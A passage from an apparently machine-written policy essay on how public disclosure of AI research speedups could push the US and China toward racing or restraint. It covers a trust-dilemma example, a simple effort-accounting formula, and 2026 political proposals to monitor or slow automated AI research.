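Suppose China's government thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will hold back. If an American company then announces a large research speedup and the estimate falls to 40%, China's best choice changes from restraint to racing. Regular disclosures showing that American companies had slowed down could raise the estimate again. In a trust dilemma, the same reporting rule can therefore encourage restraint or racing, depending on what the companies report.

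Real governments are less orderly than this. Trump postponed a voluntary testing program after a phone call, then signed a similar one 12 days later. Katzke and Futerman also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead in technology. A government can tighten chip exports or build power stations to stay ahead without believing that superintelligence is near. These measures may look the same from abroad whichever aim they serve, so another country could start racing because it misunderstood them.

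### Outsiders who could slow the race

Some of the outsiders whom disclosure would bring in may want to stop the competition, though critics of disclosure tend to count them as extra competitors. Some of the developers' leaders are looking for such help. Altman has told reporters that he discussed with White House officials the "need" to pace AI. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that after Trump's June order, Amodei proposed mandatory third-party testing that would let governments block dangerous deployments. If these executives mean it, they need legislators who understand the problem well enough to act.

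A government can also make a change large enough to matter to developers at maximum effort. In the earlier example, the developer that wanted a slower race reduced its own effort only when its rival's fell from 100 units to below 67. A company is unlikely to make such a large cut voluntarily. If a law reduced the rival's effort to 50, the developer would slow down too, even if the law allowed the developer to do more.

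To include this effect, the sum from the beginning needs another term:

change in total effort = change among existing competitors + effort of newcomers − effort that outsiders prevent.

Suppose the same three companies put in 100 units each, and disclosure brings in two newcomers abroad with 15 units each. Disclosure also raises the chance of a law that would halve the three companies' effort, removing 150 units. On average, disclosure then reduces total effort if it raises that chance by more than 30/150, or 20 percentage points. But if one of the newcomers is a government that puts in 100 units, the newcomers add 115 units, and the chance of the law has to rise by about 77 points. A small probability of a national crash program can therefore add as much expected effort as several new start-ups.

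The public record of 2026 seems to favor restraint, since it contains several proposals to monitor or stop automated research and no crash program clearly prompted by a speedup figure. But the record is biased, because politicians publicize their bills and letters, while a government might classify a military AI program. The record also comes mostly from the United States, where the leading developers are. A country without such companies has less to restrain and more reason to catch up.

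Informed outsiders may also decide to supervise the race instead of ending it. According to the AI Futures Project essay, the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it hidden from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding. After Congress learned about the bomb, it put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, and the United States kept building weapons. Axios reports that about a third of American wealth is in shares tied to AI, so legislators would also have to consider their voters' savings. They could support disclosure and testing but refuse to vote for anything that might cause a crash.

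A politician can want both to race and to restrain. In *AI Next Steps Letter*, sent to the administration in May, Banks (2026) treated Mythos as an occasion to think about the stakes of the race with China. He also asked which policies the United States would want for its own security anyway, and should therefore discuss with China "even if we knew they would cheat". A limit on letting AI agents work without human review might be one such policy, because if it prevented an accident at an American company, Americans would benefit whether or not China adopted it.
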